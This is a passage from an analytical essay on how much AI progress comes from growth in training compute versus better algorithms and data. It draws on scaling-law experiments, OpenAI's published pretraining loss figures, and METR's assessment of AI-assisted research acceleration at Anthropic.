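Small errors in the exponents also grow over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping both curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. A cruder version of the test, which also shifts the curves within the measured range, gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million x. An earlier version of the paper estimated the total at 6,930x, about twice the current 3,360x. The two scale-dependent innovations still account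 for most of the gain in all these variants, so the finding that a few innovations dominate is much more reliable than the estimated total.

The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap. Other research gives some support for scale dependence, however. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed the literature, ran small tests and found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

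The experiments also leave out much of what developers have worked on recently, because they cover only pre-training and only methods up to 2023. The 3x figure for data comes from other people's work. Ho considers data especially important here, because better data could have produced rapid progress without much growth in compute.

### Better data

Ho's own estimate of 10x a year looks too fast to come from better algorithms alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, so at 10x a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks scale dependence explains part of the difference and better data explains much of the rest.

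One argument for the importance of data is that developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text written by other AI models. Much of this new material closely resembles the tasks on which people judge models. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written examples and ratings, had reached more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. None of this evidence shows how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance with a better dataset.

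In September 2026, researchers published an experiment that measured this directly. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was from OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a huge collection from which a trained classifier had removed poor text. The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different datasets.

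With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data was equivalent to 12.0x more compute and better model recipes to 3.7x. Together they were equivalent to about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year, which is less than the 44x that multiplying the two gains would suggest. The annual rate is also much slower than Ho and colleagues' 3x. If the 1.57x rate applied at all scales, compute's share would be about 75%.

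The researchers doubted that their results from small models would hold for large ones. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully selected text. A large model may learn more from a larger, messier collection, especially if strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would train on the same pages dozens of times. Better model designs may also matter more at scale, since many of them keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Comparing how much compute small models need captures little of that benefit. The researchers also did not test synthetic data or material written by experts, on which leading companies now rely.

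A real case suggests a similar rate. Byrnes examined nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600x reduction into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. The last two multiply to 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Byrnes guessed these factors to fit the total, so the agreement with the experiment is only suggestive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar fall, 700x in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, entirely to algorithmic progress. That would be about 2.5x a year. Because the target stayed the same, developers did not need ever larger training runs to achieve this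 reduction.

Some of the gain from better data also comes from compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT while using about 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting treats this as a reduction of more than 30x, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The same applies when a large model writes or filters the training text for a smaller one.

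## Whether the claim holds after 2024, and whether compute can keep growing

The estimates so far mostly describe pre-training, which used nearly all the compute in large training runs until about 2024. Late that year, news outlets reported that leading companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, added to the doubts because it was a much larger model, but many users found its gains modest.

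A disappointing large model doesn't show that the scaling laws failed, because its loss may have fallen about as much as they predicted while another use of the same compute offered more capability. Reasoning models were one such use. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and its competitors soon followed.

### New places to spend compute

Developers make a reasoning model by adding a long stage of reinforcement learning to post-training. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The method is new, so it counts as software progress. But much of its value comes from extra compute, which developers can use for more reinforcement learning and users can use for longer reasoning.

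Longer reasoning can use far more compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer and 10^16 FLOP if it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The log-share formula does not include this hundredfold increase.

The formula can also misattribute gains from more reinforcement learning compute to better methods. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, then spends 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which improves the model as much as ten times more pre-training would have. Training compute has grown 1.1x and effective compute 10x, so compute's share of the gain is 4%. A year later, the developer uses the same methods and the same amount of pre-training but spends 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. If this raises effective compute by another 5x, compute's share is 37%,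 because total training compute rose only 1.8x. The formula attributes the other 63% to better methods, although the methods did not change.

### Faster progress from 2024

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in this measure, of 40% from October 2024.

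The April 2024 date is about five months before o1's release, so reasoning training may not explain the whole change. A more detailed analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

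The three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because software can easily check answers. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on it, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also noted that reinforcement learning, inference scaling and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the break in the trend can't show which mattered most.

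Some of the acceleration may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it quickly. If pre-training uses 10^25 FLOP, increasing reinforcement learning from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP only doubles total training compute, but a second hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about METR's 2026 update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending.

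### OpenAI's loss data

Companies rarely publish their models' pre-training loss, so until November 2026 outsiders could not easily check how much of this progress came from pre-training. That month, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and released figures for OpenAI's own base models, which have finished pre-training but not post-training (Pachocki, 2026). The models were all tested on the same text, which came from OpenAI's internal code and was kept out of training.

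The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4 despite being almost three years newer, and concluded that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The capability gains over those years were large. Epoch AI gives a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out more than a year after GPT-4 and had no reasoning training, 147 to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and 155 to GPT-5.2 Pro.

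This is the clearest evidence against the simple version of the claim. Larger pre-training runs do not appear to have driven OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025. Pre-training methods may still have improved despite the flat loss, because a company can use better methods to make a model cheaper to run at the same loss, and the published figures would not show it.

Mowshowitz also raised the concern that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss per token of 0.91 / 0.9, or 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the models may have improved somewhat during the flat stretch.

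A broader comparison covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly the ECI scores of reasoning models rise when the perplexity of the base model stays the same. They rise 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction. That half includes gains from extra compute for reinforcement learning and reasoning as well as from better methods, so it does not measure software's share. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

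### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a post by METR researchers Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The contrast depends partly on the long flat stretch. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, as much as the first line falls in about three and a half years. Still, the recent decline is large. One of OpenAI's 2026 models reached about 0.76, and overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that a model at this level began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

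The effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the loss that no model could remove, which nobody knows for this code. The table below uses the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small transformers, so it is only a rough illustration for OpenAI's models.

| Loss that no model could remove | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7x |
| 0.5 | 130x |
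| 0.6 | 1,200x |

If pre-training compute had grown 4x a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until autumn 2026, it would have risen about 130x. That growth alone could explain the entire decline, or software may have had to contribute another factor of about ten. Steady growth in effective compute would not explain the sudden change of pace, because under a scaling law it makes loss fall more and more slowly.

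One explanation, which gw (2026) argued for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved its problems and had a large stock of unused compute to draw on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, neither compute nor research sped up much in 2026, but their accumulated effects appeared together. gw called this the hypothesis to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out.

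This account fits the fact that GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as the much larger GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Part of the later decline in loss was therefore a return to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

Better data could also have helped. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cited choosing how much code to include in training as an example of the unglamorous work behind such gains. Because OpenAI measured loss on code, adding more code to the training mix would lower that loss even if the model became no better at anything else. Help from AI systems is another possible cause, but Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pre-training could conceivably arrive in 2027, which suggests that most of it had not arrived by November 2026.

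The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it used little test text. The known tokeniser change came two years before the 2026 drop, so it cannot explain the drop, though it could exaggerate the contrast with the preceding years.

Another puzzle is that capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a better base model may not gain as much from long reasoning as one would expect from its loss. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

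The published figures give loss by date, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Compute explains the decline if the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, but better methods or data explain it if the new models lie well below that curve. Determining whether AI systems found those better methods would require records of the research.

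In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the early scaling-law work at OpenAI, published Anthropic's own curve. Loss falls over time at both companies, but Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which companies now use to teach models much of what they can do. Differences in tokenisers and test text also make the two companies' numbers hard to compare.

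### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic gave METR the kind of internal records that could help. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

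*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4x when they include other companies' models.

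Outsiders cannot check the causal claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's finding concerns the change in pace, and compute could still account for a good part of the progress itself. Suppose compute's share of progress was 56% before the acceleration, as the official review's 2025 growth rates imply. If total progress then doubled while compute grew at its old rate, compute's share would fall to 28%, and software would have to improve about 3.3 times as fast as before. This assumes that when progress on the index doubles, the logarithmic growth of effective compute doubles too. Cotra (2026) made a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and got 2.5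 to 3 times.

Cotra then asked how much extra research labour that would take. In a simple economic model, research progress grows with the square root of labour and the square root of compute for experiments. Making software progress three times as fast with the same experimental compute then requires nine times the labour. Cotra settled on very roughly 10x, to allow for new ideas becoming harder to find. Most of this labour would come from AI systems, which run on large numbers of chips. An improvement found this way counts as software progress, although it depended partly on the company's compute.

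The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it at the time. Anthropic had an acceleration of about the same size in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by roughly 2x, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody credits AI assistants with the first acceleration, because they were too weak in 2024. The second could likewise be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later.

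This explanation covers both companies with one cause, but it requires Anthropic's reinforcement learning to have become large only some time after the company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR may have seen data that would settle the matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes training compute separately for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

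A larger model could also account for some of the change. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, a new and more capable line of models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. If Anthropic made the jump by concentrating more compute in one model, the remaining acceleration is smaller than 1.9x.

### Whether compute can keep growing

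Compute could stop driving progress if companies cannot keep increasing it, or if each increase brings less improvement. The doubts of late 2024 were about falling returns, and some decline is part of every scaling law. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the reducible loss, a reducible loss of 1.00 falls to 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.53, so each step is smaller than the last. Companies can offset this for a time by adding more chips, but not if they run out of power or money.

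The January 2025 edition of the official review projected that, if trends continued, the largest training runs would use about 100x more compute by the end of 2026 than those of 2023, and about 10,000x more by 2030. This implies growth of 4.6x a year through 2026 but only about 3.2x a year after that, so the projection already included a slowdown.

Developers no longer publish the numbers needed to check the first figure. An informal outside estimate, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, puts an early version of Claude Mythos at around 10^27 FLOP. That is 100x the published figure for Inflection-2 in 2023, so the projection looks roughly right. However, undisclosed runs in 2023 may have been larger, which would raise the compute needed to match the projection.

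The review also anticipated data centres that draw 1 to 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1 gigawatt in 2026. Suppose such a site performs 10^12 operations per second for each watt and keeps its chips 40% busy. In 100 days it could complete:

10^9 watts × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is more than enough for the 2026 projection. A run of 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for Inflection-2, would need about 29 gigawatts on the same assumptions. If chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year until 2030, it would need 7.5 gigawatts, or just under 4 if the run also lasted twice as long. The 2030 projection is therefore within the review's range for power, but only with steadily more efficient chips and very long training runs. Developers could also spread a run across several sites, but they would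 have to move huge amounts of data between them.

Money may be the tighter limit. If the compute available per dollar also improved 1.4x a year, a hundredfold increase in the largest run's compute over four years would raise its cost about 26-fold. Investors would have to expect revenue to grow on a similar scale. Training also competes for chips with research experiments and serving customers.

Data limits the gains from additional compute more than it limits the supply of compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and data grow in equal proportion, so 10,000x more compute requires 100x more parameters and 100x more text. Useful human writing is not growing nearly that fast. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly or on text written by AI models, and reinforcement learning generates its own data from attempts at problems. How much further compute improves models will depend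 partly on how far these substitutes can replace new human text.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow software progress too, because researchers need compute for experiments and some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that Anthropic's acceleration counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The acceleration does not test the more moderate possibility that compute limits progress to several times its present pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck within the next 12 months but was not confident about this, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks from the public version of the report.
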